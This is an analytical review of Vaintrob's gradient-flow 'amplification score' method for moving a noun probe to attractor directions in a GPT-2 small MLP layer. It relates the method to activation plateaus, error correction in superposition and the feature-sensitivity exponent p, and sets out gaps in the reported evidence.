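The score's sign can also depend on τ. Suppose the neuron's output stops rising once the component passes 3. The score along u₁ is then 0.99 at τ = 1 and −0.16 at τ = 3, because the layer amplifies moderate components but caps very large ones. Vaintrob reports that, for most of the simple features the method finds, the layer amplifies the feature at one threshold and attenuates it at another. Moving downhill on A instead of uphill finds directions that the layer attenuates.

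If the example had 768 such neurons, all perpendicular to one another, it would have at least 768 attractors, each with a score of 1. Vaintrob reports only four for GPT-2 small, so its layer can't be a collection of separate gates like these.

### Stopping early

We can stop the flow early. Vaintrob ran the noun probe to its attractor but also tried short flows, which often but not always moved a probe or an activation strongly towards the feature most active in it.

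A complete flow discards nearly everything about the starting probe. If there are only four attractors, the end point only places the probe in one of four groups. A short flow keeps more of the original direction, but the result depends on the step size and on when we stop. In the two-neuron example, the probes that started 10° apart are 27° apart after two steps and 63° apart after four, and the angle approaches 90° as the flow continues.

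Stopping early can also make researchers count too many attractors. Two probes in the same basin may still be some distance apart when the flow ends, so a researcher who groups end points by similarity could count them as two attractors. Vaintrob found that incomplete ascent tended to produce more apparent maxima. One check is to continue each flow from its supposed end point and see whether the probe moves.

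### Whitening

In the two-neuron example, activations vary equally in every direction, but in a language model they vary much more in some directions than in others. Many activations in the sample might then reach a fixed threshold, such as 1, along one direction while none reach it along another, which would leave one of the two groups empty.

Vaintrob's main version avoids this by whitening the activations. We subtract the average activation, then replace x with y = Σ^−½ x, where Σ is the covariance matrix from the previous section. The whitened activations have variance 1 in every direction, so τ is measured in standard deviations. The flow runs over unit vectors q in the whitened space.

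Each q corresponds to two vectors in the original space, a filter w = Σ^−½ q and a pattern d = Σ^½ q. They are related by d = Σw, as in the work of Haufe and colleagues on brain recordings. The gain in the whitened score is w′J(x)d, which means we nudge the activation along the pattern and use the filter to measure how much of the nudge comes out of the layer. The residual connection still cancels, because w · d = 1.

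A probe's starting point in whitened space therefore depends on whether it is a filter or a pattern. A logistic regression probe is a filter, so it starts along Σ^½ w, while the difference of means Δμ is a pattern, so it starts along Σ^−½ Δμ. The two starting points are the same when Σw points along Δμ, as it does for the Fisher discriminant. Two noun probes with low cosine similarity in the original space may therefore start in the same place and end at the same attractor. Whitening removes some of the instability that noise-cancelling weights cause.

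It helps only if we convert the probe correctly. If we mistake the probe (1, −1) from the earlier two-channel example for a pattern, the corresponding filter is Σ⁻¹(1, −1) = (2, −3). Its output is twice the signal minus the disturbance, so the flow starts from a filter that picks up the disturbance the original probe cancelled.

Vaintrob calls whitening a technicality, since most of the results hold without it. Its details do affect the exact set of maxima, however.

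Putting v on both sides of J is another simplification, because it treats a direction as having the same role before and after the layer. This is plausible because the layer adds to the activation in the residual stream rather than replacing it. Vaintrob reports that more elaborate versions, which let directions shift from layer to layer, mostly behaved the same. But an early version of this kind had around 100 attractors, so the set-up seems to affect the number of attractors more than their general character.

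### What the method needs

Computing the score requires the weights of one MLP layer, a sample of the activations that enter it, and a threshold. Labels are needed only to train the probe that supplies the starting direction. Vaintrob found that a fairly small sample was enough, but that a sample with a sufficiently skewed mix of text could change the attractors.

Each step takes little computation because the activations in the sample stay fixed while v moves. We can run the network once, calculate the slope of σ at all 3,072 neurons for each activation, and save the results. For 10,000 activations, that is about 31 million numbers. Each step then sorts the activations into two groups by their component along v, averages the saved slopes in each group, and multiplies a few vectors by W_in and W_out. This takes roughly 50 million arithmetic operations, which a laptop can do in well under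 a second.

The flow takes little compute partly because A(v) depends on only one MLP layer, so A(v) contains no information about whether later layers use the amplified component. Vaintrob compares the flow with MELBO, which takes later layers into account, but the two scores can differ sharply. For example, a purely linear stretch of network might pass a vector on strongly, so that MELBO's score is high while A is zero. *Deep Causal Transcoding* covers more of the network by fitting a shallow MLP to the effects of interventions across ten or more layers, and reports that the fitted weights are highly interpretable. One could also define an amplification score over several layers by using their Jacobian in place of J, but every activation in the sample would then need its surrounding text, because attention layers mix information between tokens.

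## Where did the noun probe end up?

The noun probe ended up at a direction that activates on abstract nouns, one of only four attractors that Vaintrob found. The result is preliminary, and Vaintrob invited readers to look for bugs. Vaintrob did the project in about a week with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and estimated that it would have taken over a year without AI help.

### The model

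Vaintrob used a version of GPT-2 small without layer normalisation, which Heimersheim (2024) made in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*. Heimersheim replaced each activation's own scaling factor with a fixed average. Doing this everywhere at once ruined the model, so Heimersheim changed the normalisation steps gradually while training the model on about 500 million tokens of web text in total. On the Pile, a text collection used only for testing, the best version had a prediction loss of 2.90, compared with 2.85 for GPT-2 small with the same extra training and its normalisation intact.

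The modified model predicts text almost as well, but it may work somewhat differently inside. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed normalisation from all four sizes of GPT-2, and they advise caution in treating such models as stand-ins for the originals. They found that in GPT-2 Medium, the first token of a text has an activation nearly ten times as long as those of other tokens, while in the version without normalisation its length is unremarkable. A few very long activations can dominate the covariance matrix used for whitening, so the attractors of ordinary GPT-2 could be somewhat different.

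### Scores before any flow

Vaintrob first compared the amplification scores of several kinds of direction. Random directions score about zero by construction. Random vectors with the same covariance as real activations also score about zero. Activations from real text score consistently higher, so covariance alone can't explain the difference.

SAE directions score higher still. Vaintrob used two SAE dictionaries, one coarse and one fine. A coarse latent covers a broad property, and several fine latents cover parts of it. For example, a coarse latent for animals might correspond to fine ones for dogs, birds and fish. The fine latents scored 0.104 on average, and the coarse ones scored 0.140.

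These differences in gain are small compared with the score of 1 for the gates in the two-neuron example. Still, the ranking is some evidence that the score is related to features, because the formula doesn't use SAEs.

SAE latents, however, are not even approximately local maxima. If a noun probe already matched an SAE latent for nouns perfectly, the flow would still move it away from that latent. So anyone who regards SAE latents as the network's features should expect a complete flow to carry a probe past its feature. Pushing a score to its maximum is also risky in general. Heimersheim, whose work on error correction inspired the experiment, reports that brute-force optimisation of a different score, based on how a model responds to disturbances, finds "pathological directions".

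### The four attractors

Vaintrob started the flow from more than a hundred thousand token activations, and every run ended at one of four points.

| Attractor | Tokens with the largest component | Cosine with the abstract-noun attractor |
|---|---|---|
| "the" | the word "the" | close to −1 |
| Whitespace | spaces | −0.28 |
| Word continuation | tokens from the middle of words, and apostrophes | 0.28 |
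| Abstract nouns | abstract nouns | 1 |

The search covers more than 700 dimensions but returns only four points, which Vaintrob finds surprising. The mathematics in the previous section makes this less surprising, because with fixed groups there would normally be only two end points in any number of dimensions. Finding four suggests that M changes as the direction turns, but not enough to create many separate peaks. The search also only includes flows that start from activations of ordinary text. A probe is not an activation, so there might be other attractors that only flows from probes reach.

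The labels come from the top-activating tokens and from steered text. "The" and whitespace were easy to name. For the word-continuation attractor, Vaintrob generated 24 continuations of ordinary prompts and published a slightly selected few. They contain invented names, broken words and stray apostrophes. About half of the 24 were also crude or hostile, with swearing and slang, and Florida came up often. Vaintrob thinks the model learned the hostility from ordinary text, reasoning that nobody had fine-tuned it. Heimersheim had fine-tuned it, but on general web text, so the explanation probably still holds.

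The published continuations for the abstract-noun attractor were also mildly selected from 24. Vaintrob considers the "abstract noun" label fairly unambiguous and describes the text as cheerful, like a child insisting on a happy ending. In one continuation, Jean-Jacques Rousseau tweets about the worst storm ever to hit Paris. The samples include "joy" and "violence", but also concrete terms such as "playground", "vehicles" and "parking spot", and most read like newspaper reports. Nobody has published a comparison of how many abstract nouns appear in steered and unsteered text, so the label rests more on which tokens activate the direction than on the text the model writes when steered along it.

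### Two opposite ends of one axis

The abstract-noun and word-continuation attractors have a cosine of 0.28, which is an angle of about 74 degrees. In 768 dimensions, that makes them clearly related, although Vaintrob thought of them as opposites because of their tone. The "the" direction is the one opposite to abstract nouns.

The opposition is very close to exact, but not quite. If it were exact, whitespace would have a cosine of 0.28 with "the", because its cosine with abstract nouns is −0.28, but the reported figure is 0.06. Assuming all the cosines come from the same space, the two attractors are at least about 13 degrees from exact opposition.

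A simple noise gate doesn't explain opposite attractors. In the two-neuron example, reversing a gated direction gave it a negative score. The gain at each activation is the same for v and −v, since the two minus signs cancel in v′J(x)v. So if two exactly opposite directions both score above zero at a positive threshold, the layer's average gain must be higher at both ends of the axis than in the middle. If this holds approximately for "the" and abstract nouns, layer 6 would be spreading tokens apart along a single axis, with "the" at one end and abstract nouns at the other, rather than just letting through a noun signal and suppressing noise.

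A direction that responds to abstract nouns may be useful to the network because it separates them from articles. The label "noun" would then describe only half of that distinction.

### The noun probe

Vaintrob trained a noun probe and moved it by gradient flow to a maximum. The probe went "confidently (and perhaps unsurprisingly)" to the abstract-noun attractor. Vaintrob called the question settled, then asked "Is it really a noun feature though?" and did not answer.

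The stated reason for trying this was that short flows had often worked in earlier experiments, "though not always". Vaintrob calls those experiments rough and gives no success rate. They are also only indirect evidence for the noun result, because the noun probe's flow wasn't short.

Vaintrob adds that the probe behaved differently in another setting and refers readers to an appendix. The appendix covers the attractors of an earlier version of the experiment, but does not separately describe the noun probe's path or end point.

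Vaintrob doesn't say which texts and labels the probe was trained on, how accurate it was, or whether it was a logistic regression or a difference of means. The choice between those two methods affects where the probe starts in whitened space. It would also help to know whether noun probes trained on different samples all reach the same attractor.

The most useful missing number is the cosine between the initial probe and the attractor, which would show how similar the probe already was to its end point.

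Vaintrob also gives no results for other probes. A verb probe, or a probe trained on shuffled labels, might go to the abstract-noun attractor too. A noun probe might go there mainly because its negative examples contain many articles, which would push it away from "the" and so towards abstract nouns.

Since the code is public and each flow takes little computation, most of these gaps would be easy to fill.

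### Removing the context

To test how much the attractors depend on the sample of activations, Vaintrob repeated the search on text that keeps only bigram statistics, meaning how often each token follows any given token. In such text, each pair of neighbouring tokens is plausible but the whole makes no sense, as in "the end of course it was born in the". One can get the bigram statistics from the weights alone by running GPT-2 on single tokens and recording its next-token predictions.

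The search returned nearly the same directions as before, including those for "the", whitespace and word continuation. It also found two new ones that fire on spaces. Only the abstract-noun attractor disappeared, and a direction for mid-word fragments took its place.

Vaintrob found this result promising because most of the attractors survived the loss of all wider context, and the one that vanished, abstract nouns, was the one he would expect to lose first. That seems fair as a judgment of the method in general, but the result is less encouraging for the noun probe, which had flowed to the abstract-noun attractor. On bigram text the probe would have to end somewhere else, although neither its weights nor the network's had changed.

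One possible explanation is that the attractor depends on information from further back in the sentence, which attention has brought to each token by layer 6. Another is that GPT-2 processes nonsensical bigram text unusually, so its activations no longer resemble those on real text. A shortage of nouns is unlikely to be the cause, because a noun is still the most likely kind of word after "the" in bigram text.

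Vaintrob suggests that using short texts written by GPT-2 as the sample could help separate these explanations. These texts also come from the weights alone, but they have ordinary context. Vaintrob suspects that all four attractors would return, but hasn't run the experiment.

### Changing the score

The earlier version of the experiment let directions shift between layers. Two of its roughly 100 attractors lay near attractors in the final set of four.

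The direction near word continuation fired on the first tokens of surnames, mostly in men's names. On bigram text, its counterpart fired on the beginnings of made-up names, such as the "Ch" in "Chof-old". In the simpler version, the neighbouring direction fired on apostrophes and tokens from the middle of words. The start of a surname and the middle of a word are quite different, so a small change in direction can change the label.

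The tokens that most activated the direction near abstract nouns included God, Buddhism and democracy, but also bicycles and bananas. Vaintrob still considers "abstract nouns" the best description, with a philosophical or religious leaning, and nicknamed the direction "Names of God". Bicycles and bananas fit "noun" better than "abstract noun", while the religious terms suggest a subject rather than a grammatical category. If the probe ended up here in the earlier version, that would support a different label from the one in the simpler version.

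A larger set of attractors would make the end point more informative. Knowing which attractor a probe reached gives at most two bits of information about the probe if there are four attractors, and up to 6.6 bits if there are 100. Vaintrob also tried other ways of enlarging the set, one of which produced 40 directions. The next interpretable directions to appear fired on prepositions, pronouns, numerals and linking words. If a noun probe still ended on nouns with these alternatives available, that would be stronger evidence than if the only alternatives were "the", spaces and word fragments.

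### Other layers and models

With the simpler score, Vaintrob found three to six attractors in every layer and model examined. The kinds of attractor were mostly similar across layers and GPT-2 models, though new kinds occasionally appeared.

A Llama model also had a small number of attractors, of similar types. This is a reasonably demanding comparison, because Llama tokenizes text differently and uses a different nonlinearity in its MLPs. Llama models also normally have a form of layer normalisation, so the small number of attractors probably isn't just a result of removing normalisation from GPT-2.

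Vaintrob reports no noun probe for Llama or for the other layers, so finding similar attractors there doesn't replicate the noun-probe result or show that a noun probe would flow to one. Vaintrob guesses that the attractors generally don't behave like features in the usual sense, and that their effects on text are by-products of some computation in the layer. The possible exception is the abstract-noun attractor, which was fairly consistently associated with nouns, especially nouns for types and kinds of thing.

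### Running the flow downhill

Vaintrob also ran the flow downhill, towards directions that the layer attenuates. This attenuation could keep a strong signal from growing without limit. At the same threshold as before, this search found two new directions. Claude labelled them "mid-word fragments" and "function words", and Vaintrob hadn't had time to examine them further.

The four amplified and two attenuated directions lie almost entirely in the same three dimensions, which account for 97.6% of their length. For six unrelated directions, the best three dimensions would account for only about half of the squared length. The directions in which activations vary most explain part of this, and Vaintrob says that is the most likely way the findings could turn out to be uninteresting.

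The two new labels are nearly the same as two of the old ones. "The" is a function word, and the word-continuation attractor fires on tokens from the middle of words. Yet at this threshold the layer amplifies one direction of each pair and attenuates the other, so a label based on top-activating tokens isn't enough to tell what a direction does in the network.

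## Are the directions a model protects from noise its features?

Moving a probe uphill on the amplification score would be arbitrary if the score were unrelated to features. A theory of how networks compute in superposition suggests that they are related. If features interfere with each other, a network has to suppress the interference without losing the features, so a direction it protects from noise is likely to be a feature. Experiments give some support to the claim that networks protect features in this way, but much less to the claim that every direction they protect is a feature.

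The theory is appealing partly because it might separate what the network computes from what is merely common in its data. Vaintrob's *in search of natural features* retells a thought experiment by Lucius Bushnaq in which a network represents elephants only by combining its features for "gray", "animal" and "large". If elephants form a cluster in the data, an SAE may still give them their own latent, even though the network has no elephant variable. "Noun" might also be a combination of this kind. The way the network handles noise might show whether it is, which labelled examples of nouns can't do.

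### Why computing in superposition creates noise

Storing many features in few dimensions is easier than computing with them. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel, Vaintrob et al., 2024) studies the computation. Its basic task is to determine, for every pair in a list of on-or-off features, whether both are on. One neuron can do this for one pair, because relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both features are 1 and 0 otherwise. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons.

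The more efficient solution connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, and the neuron fires when at least two features in its subset are on. Averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both feature 1 and feature 2 shows whether both are on. This works if few features are on at a time, because the other features then seldom activate many of those neurons.

They will set off some, though, so the answer contains a small error, which becomes part of the next layer's input. Over many layers the error can grow exponentially. If it started at 0.01 and tripled at each layer, it would reach 0.81 after four layers, and a feature that is off would be hard to tell from one that is on. Hänni and colleagues prevent this by following each computing layer with an error-correction layer that only shrinks the interference. With these layers, a network of width d can imitate a circuit with roughly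 d^1.5 features at every step, even if the circuit is very deep.

The result shows that error correction is enough to make deep computation in superposition work when features are binary and rarely on. It doesn't prove that real networks compute this way. Hänni and colleagues add that their whole way of looking at the problem "could turn out to be thoroughly confused".

If networks correct errors, the correction should depend on direction. Interference from many features adds up to a vector with small components along many feature directions, whereas a feature that is present adds a large component along its own direction. So later layers should respond more to a push along one feature direction than to a push of the same length spread over several.

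### What it costs to protect a direction

Computing with features also takes more weights than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, show that n neurons can store a number of features that grows exponentially with n, but can compute at most about n²/log n of them in tasks such as taking the AND of pairs. For networks that make no errors, the proof counts the tasks an architecture can perform. An architecture that can perform N different tasks depending on its weights needs at least log₂ N bits in those weights to specify which one.

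Vaintrob applies the same kind of counting to denoising, which means removing noise along a direction. Suppose a layer can denoise k directions fixed in advance. Under a mild independence assumption, other settings of its weights could denoise any subset of those directions and send the rest to roughly zero. That gives 2^k different layers, so the weights need at least k bits, one per direction. Vaintrob concludes that a denoised direction is "evidence of work by a model", and therefore evidence that the direction matters.

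The argument requires only one bit per denoised direction, so the two matrices of an MLP in GPT-2 small, which contain about 4.7 million weights at 16 bits each, could have up to 75 million denoised directions under it.

The argument is also about directions fixed in advance, whereas the flow searches for the direction that the existing weights amplify most. Even random weights would amplify some direction most, without training having done anything to favor it. Similarly, Hänni and colleagues prove that a linear readout can recover the AND of any two features from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, and they warn that a probe may therefore succeed on something the network never uses. Running the flow on a layer with shuffled weights would show how high the maxima are without training.

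The argument works better for the noun probe before it moves. The probe's direction comes from labelled activations, not from a search over the layer's weights, so a high starting score would be harder to dismiss. Vaintrob doesn't report that score.

### Activation plateaus

The first experiments tested whether language models ignore small disturbances. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel turned activations from an early layer of GPT-2 small towards random directions, without changing their length, and measured how much the next-token predictions changed. In their example, the predictions barely changed until the activation had turned by about 40 degrees. When they started from artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the predictions changed right away. The region around a real activation where the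 predictions barely change is called an activation plateau.

The plateau ended sooner when Heimersheim and Mendel turned the activation towards another real activation than when they turned it in a random direction. They explain that the difference between two real activations should involve only a few hundred features. A random disturbance changes thousands of features slightly, and few of those changes are large enough to get past the error correction.

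This suggested that one could find features by searching for the most sensitive directions. A first check varied the direction between one real activation and two random ones, and the sensitivity peaked at the real one. But that covers only two of the many ways to turn in 768 dimensions. And a mixture of several hundred features shouldn't be a peak for every turn, because turning towards one of its features should increase the sensitivity.

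Heimersheim also warned that the plateaus might just mean that GPT-2 "is weird if you go off distribution". Hänni and colleagues saw the plateaus as a possible sign of error correction, but called them weak evidence for it.

MELBO ("mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors"), a method by Andrew Mack and Alexander Turner, searches for sensitive directions. It adds a vector of fixed length to the activations at one layer and uses gradient ascent to find the direction that moves the activations at a later layer the farthest. This requires no labels, and the resulting vectors often steer the model in ways people can interpret. However, a direction with a large effect needn't be a single feature, since two features together might move the later activations farther than either would alone.

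### Comparing a direction with mixtures

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, therefore test whether a direction is more sensitive than mixtures of it with another direction. Their main experiments use Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with nine billion parameters. At layer 2, they rotate an activation x towards a unit vector d that is perpendicular to it:

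x(α) = cos(α) x + sin(α) |x| d

This keeps the length of the activation constant. They run the rest of the model and measure how far the activation at the second-to-last layer has moved, taking the median over 30 short texts. The plateau breaks at the smallest angle α where this distance exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold for each pair of directions at half the largest response that the less responsive direction can produce.

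They then repeat the measurement for mixtures, cos(φ) d₁ + sin(φ) d₂, of two perpendicular directions. Let α₁ and α₂ be the angles at which d₁ and d₂ break the plateau on their own. They fit the angles for the mixtures with the equation

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

and choose the exponent p that fits best. Dividing by sin α₁ and sin α₂ removes any difference in sensitivity between d₁ and d₂, so p depends only on how the mixtures compare with them.

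Suppose the model is equally sensitive to d₁ and d₂. If p = 2, every mixture of them breaks the plateau at the same angle, because cos²φ + sin²φ is always 1, so nothing distinguishes d₁ and d₂ from any other perpendicular pair in the same plane. If p is above 2, mixtures break the plateau at a larger angle than d₁ or d₂ alone. For an even mixture, sin α must be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as for d₁ alone, or 1.12 times as large when p = 3.

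As p grows without limit, this factor approaches 1.41 and each direction has its own threshold. The two-neuron layer in the earlier example behaves like this. If we start from an activation of zero, the MLP adds nothing until the component along u₁ or u₂ exceeds 1, so a vector halfway between them has to be 1.41 long to have any effect.

Superposition gives another reason to look for p above 2. When p = 2, the response depends on a quadratic form v′Av. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that A has at most as many nonzero eigenvalues as the residual stream has dimensions, so it can't single out the much larger number of features that superposition allows. Among unit vectors, such a form normally has only two peaks, as the amplification score does when the groups of activations stay fixed. When p is above 2, each feature direction can be a separate peak.

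Some of these peaks may be extremely narrow, though. For example, if d₂ needs twice as large a push as d₁ to break the plateau, and p is 2.42, the fitted equation implies that a search for greater sensitivity in their plane would settle on d₂ only if it started within about 1 degree of it. The search would go to d₁ if it started anywhere else between the two. So even if every feature has p above 2, a method that climbs towards the most sensitive directions could miss nearly all of them.

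### Which directions have p above 2?

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured p for three kinds of direction that might be features. The first kind, contrastive directions, are difference-of-means probes built from matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They used 33 of these, 14 for concepts such as wealth and gender, ten for natural languages and nine for programming languages. The other two kinds were the 33 most active latents of an SAE and a set of MELBO directions.

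They compared these with random directions, principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) and random differences. A random difference is built like a contrastive direction but from unrelated texts, so it reflects the covariance of real activations without any shared concept.

| Kind of direction | Mean p | 95% interval | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6.2% |
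| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3.3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 0.5% |

The last column applies the formula for even mixtures to the mean p. The effect is fairly small, since even for contrastive directions a mixture needs only about 6% more. Contrastive directions and SAE latents still differ clearly from the baselines. The evidence for MELBO is weaker because its interval almost reaches 2.

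The contrastive result also held in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also varied the layers, the threshold, the type of text and how they measured the response, and the mean p stayed between 2.24 and 2.63.

In another test, they gradually rotated 40 pairs of contrastive directions towards random ones. The median p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. We would expect this if contrastive directions lie near something the network privileges, though not necessarily exactly on it.

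Steering doesn't reveal this difference between single directions and mixtures. Wealth and gender have a p of 2.40 as a pair, so the network is less sensitive to their mixtures. But when the researchers steered Gemma towards poverty and female gender at once, it wrote about a homeless woman with no money, and the text was as easy to interpret as the text from either direction alone. So fluent, on-topic text from a steered model is poor evidence that the steering direction is a single feature.

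### A network with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tried their method on an artificial network that Vaintrob designed. The network receives a long list of numbers, two of them 1 and the rest 0, with random noise added to every number, and has to restore the clean list. Each position in the list is a feature, so its direction is known exactly. The network has 1,024 neurons and 4, 8 or 16 times as many features.

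For the true feature directions, p was between 3 and 3.4. It fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine of about 0.8 with the true ones, and to 2 for random directions. A p of about 2.3 in a language model could therefore mean that the contrastive directions are imperfect versions of features whose own p is higher, or that the features of language models have a lower p.

Results from the artificial network can't distinguish between these possibilities. The researchers drew its weights at random and tuned only two scaling factors, so it can't show whether training produces error correction, though it does support their way of measuring p. They attach little importance to the exact values.

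Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim discuss other explanations for the results in language models. Plateaus might be a general kind of robustness that models learn in training, unrelated to interference. Or real activations might lie on a curved surface of fewer dimensions, and later layers might pull small deviations back to it without using any fixed feature directions. They argue that, whatever causes the plateaus, the network still responds differently to the candidate features than to the baselines. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the network protects its features from interference.

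### Searching for the highest p

If features have a high p, searching for directions that maximise p might find them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried this and tentatively concluded that the search finds directions with a high p "that do not otherwise behave like features". A p above 2 therefore seems necessary for being a feature but not sufficient. They call the experiments preliminary and haven't published them, so it isn't clear which tests the directions failed.

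This is the result that matters most for the flow, because Vaintrob also maximises a property that features tend to have. A difference in averages is little help in a search for extremes. Suppose, for example, that a network has 10,000 features among 100 million directions that are worth telling apart. If 99% of the features pass some test and only 0.1% of the other directions do, then 9,900 features pass, along with about 100,000 directions that aren't features.

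The amplification score shows a similar pattern. SAE latents score higher on average than ordinary activations, but the flow moves the probe away from them to a few attractors, most of which Vaintrob doubts are features.

It is also still unclear whether a high p is necessary, because the evidence comes from candidate features. The artificial network would be a good place to check both claims. As future work, the researchers suggest maximising p there to see whether the search returns the known features.

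### The J-lens test

A later experiment raised doubts about p itself. It used directions from the J-lens, a method Anthropic introduced in 2026 for finding the words a model is poised to output. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the method averages the Jacobian from one layer to a later one and uses it to translate activations into vocabulary tokens. This gives each token a direction in the earlier layer. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports that the main claims replicated in Qwen3.6-27B, and describes the J-lens as useful in practice but limited.

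In the same model, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured p for 100 pairs of J-lens directions for Chinese words and did not find the raised p that the contrastive directions had. English words were harder to test because their directions overlapped so much that only one pair had a cosine below 0.1.

Either the J-lens directions don't match the model's features, or p fails to detect some directions that matter. Since the J-lens seems to work well otherwise, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim lowered their trust in both methods.

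The distinction between filters and patterns might explain part of the conflict. A J-lens direction is a filter if it describes how to read a word's score from an activation. The contrastive directions are patterns, and the SAE and MELBO directions are also vectors that one adds to an activation. Pushing an activation along a filter may be a poor way to produce the feature the filter reads. If so, one should also convert a logistic regression noun probe to a pattern before measuring its p.

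### From p to the amplification score

Evidence about p only partly supports the amplification score, because the two measures can give conflicting results for the same direction. The score measures how one MLP layer amplifies a component on ordinary text. Measuring p involves disturbing the activation and recording the total effect, in any direction, many layers later.

A network could use a noun feature through a neuron that fires only when the noun component is large, and then writes to a perpendicular direction that makes a verb more likely. The neuron writes nothing along the noun direction, so it adds nothing to that direction's amplification score. But it creates a threshold for noun signals, so p could be well above 2.

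A layer can also amplify a direction, and later layers can ignore or undo the change. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's contributions to the residual stream in five of seven major families of open models. A direction that layer 6 amplifies strongly may therefore not have a strong effect on the output.

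Vaintrob made one rough attempt to connect the two measures. At an early layer of GPT-2 XL, Vaintrob took directions with extreme amplification scores, disturbed activations along pairs of them, and drew the boundary of the plateau, which was dented and far from circular. Vaintrob sees this as further evidence that the model treats the directions as special. But Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found an exponent above 2, which gives a boundary that bulges outwards and has no dents. Depending on where Vaintrob's dents are, some mixtures of the directions might even break the plateau sooner than the directions themselves, which would count against those directions being features.

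Vaintrob reports no value of p for these pairs, and notes that principal components may explain part of the shape. Principal components may also matter in GPT-2 small, where the top three account for 84% of the length of the six amplified and attenuated directions. In Gemma, principal components had a p close to 2.

The p study is more informative about the noun probe's starting direction than about its attractor. A difference-of-means noun probe is built the same way as the study's contrastive directions, so we can reasonably expect its p to be above 2, although those directions covered tense, number and person but no part of speech. The flow then turns the probe by an unknown angle. Turning contrastive directions towards random ones lowered their p, but the attractor isn't a random direction, so its p might be higher or lower than the probe's. If it is close to 2, the flow has moved the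 probe from a direction that the network treats specially to one that it doesn't.

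## Does the end point tell us what the probe detects?

Even if the network treats the attractor specially, the attractor may not be what the noun probe detected. Vaintrob's result shows that the probe flows to the abstract-noun direction, but concluding that the probe detects that direction requires a further argument.

Vaintrob concedes two difficulties with that argument: SAE latents are not maxima of the score, and principal components may explain much of the result. The difficulties about accuracy, information and sensitivity to the starting point are not in Vaintrob's write-up, but follow from how the flow works and from the numbers Vaintrob reports.

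### The case for moving the probe

A trained probe is a noisy estimate. In *stefanhex's shortform*, Heimersheim argues that we shouldn't expect logistic regression to return a feature's direction, and is less sure that the difference of means returns it when features are correlated.

To estimate how large the noise might be, suppose each probe is a common direction plus independent noise. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the noise in one probe is nearly perpendicular to the noise in another, so the cosine between two probes is roughly the square of the cosine between either probe and the common direction. The ten toxicity probes described earlier had an average cosine of 0.25 with one another, so each would have a cosine of about 0.5 with the common direction, well below the 1 that a probe without noise would have.

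A short flow could provide some of it. If the groups of activations stay fixed, the probe's component along each eigenvector of the symmetric part of M grows by a factor of e^(2λt) before rescaling, where λ is that eigenvector's score and t is the time. Random noise is spread over hundreds of directions that mostly score about zero, so it barely grows while the high-scoring components grow.

For example, suppose a probe has a component of 0.5 along a noun feature and 0.1 along a second direction that scores twice as high, and the rest is noise that scores zero. When the noun component has tripled, the second has grown ninefold. After rescaling, the probe's cosine with the noun feature has risen from 0.5 to 0.77. But when the noun component has grown eightfold, the second has grown 64-fold. The cosine with the noun feature has then fallen to 0.53, and the cosine with the second direction is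 0.84. If the flow continues, the cosine with the noun feature falls toward zero.

This fits Vaintrob's observation that short flows often, but not always, moved probes towards their most active feature. Other researchers have cleaned up directions in a similar way. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (2025) applies an SAE to both linear probes and differences of means. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) describes earlier work on GPT-2 XL, in which removing apparently irrelevant latents from a steering vector sometimes improved steering. It also warns that decomposing steering vectors directly with an SAE can mislead. For instance, an SAE can only add latents, while a difference between two averages may require subtracting some. The flow avoids this problem because it accepts any direction.

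The other advantage of the flow is that its end point is a property of the network. Two researchers with different collections of labelled nouns would find the same attractors, as long as they used the same layer, threshold and sample of activations.

However, a flow must run to completion to reach an attractor, and by then it is no longer near the original probe. The noun probe's flow was complete, so the argument about noise gives it little support.

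Averaging several probes is a simpler way to reduce noise. With ten probes like the toxicity probes, it would raise the cosine with their common direction from 0.5 to about 0.88. But averaging can't remove an error that all the probes share, such as a weight on "comes after *the*". A flow might remove that error if the layer amplifies nouns but not that position, which would be a better reason to use a flow than noise reduction.

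### The moved vector is a different classifier

The amplification score doesn't measure how well the probe separates nouns from other tokens, so the probe may get worse at this as it moves. Suppose nouns and other tokens form two equally large Gaussian clouds, each with variance 1 in every direction, and their centres are 3 apart. The best probe classifies 93% of tokens correctly. A probe at 60 degrees to it classifies 77% correctly, and one at 80 degrees classifies 60% correctly.

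Vaintrob doesn't report how well the abstract-noun attractor classifies nouns. To test this fairly, a researcher would convert the end point to a filter, as described earlier, choose a new boundary for it on the training tokens, and then score it and the original probe on the same held-out tokens.

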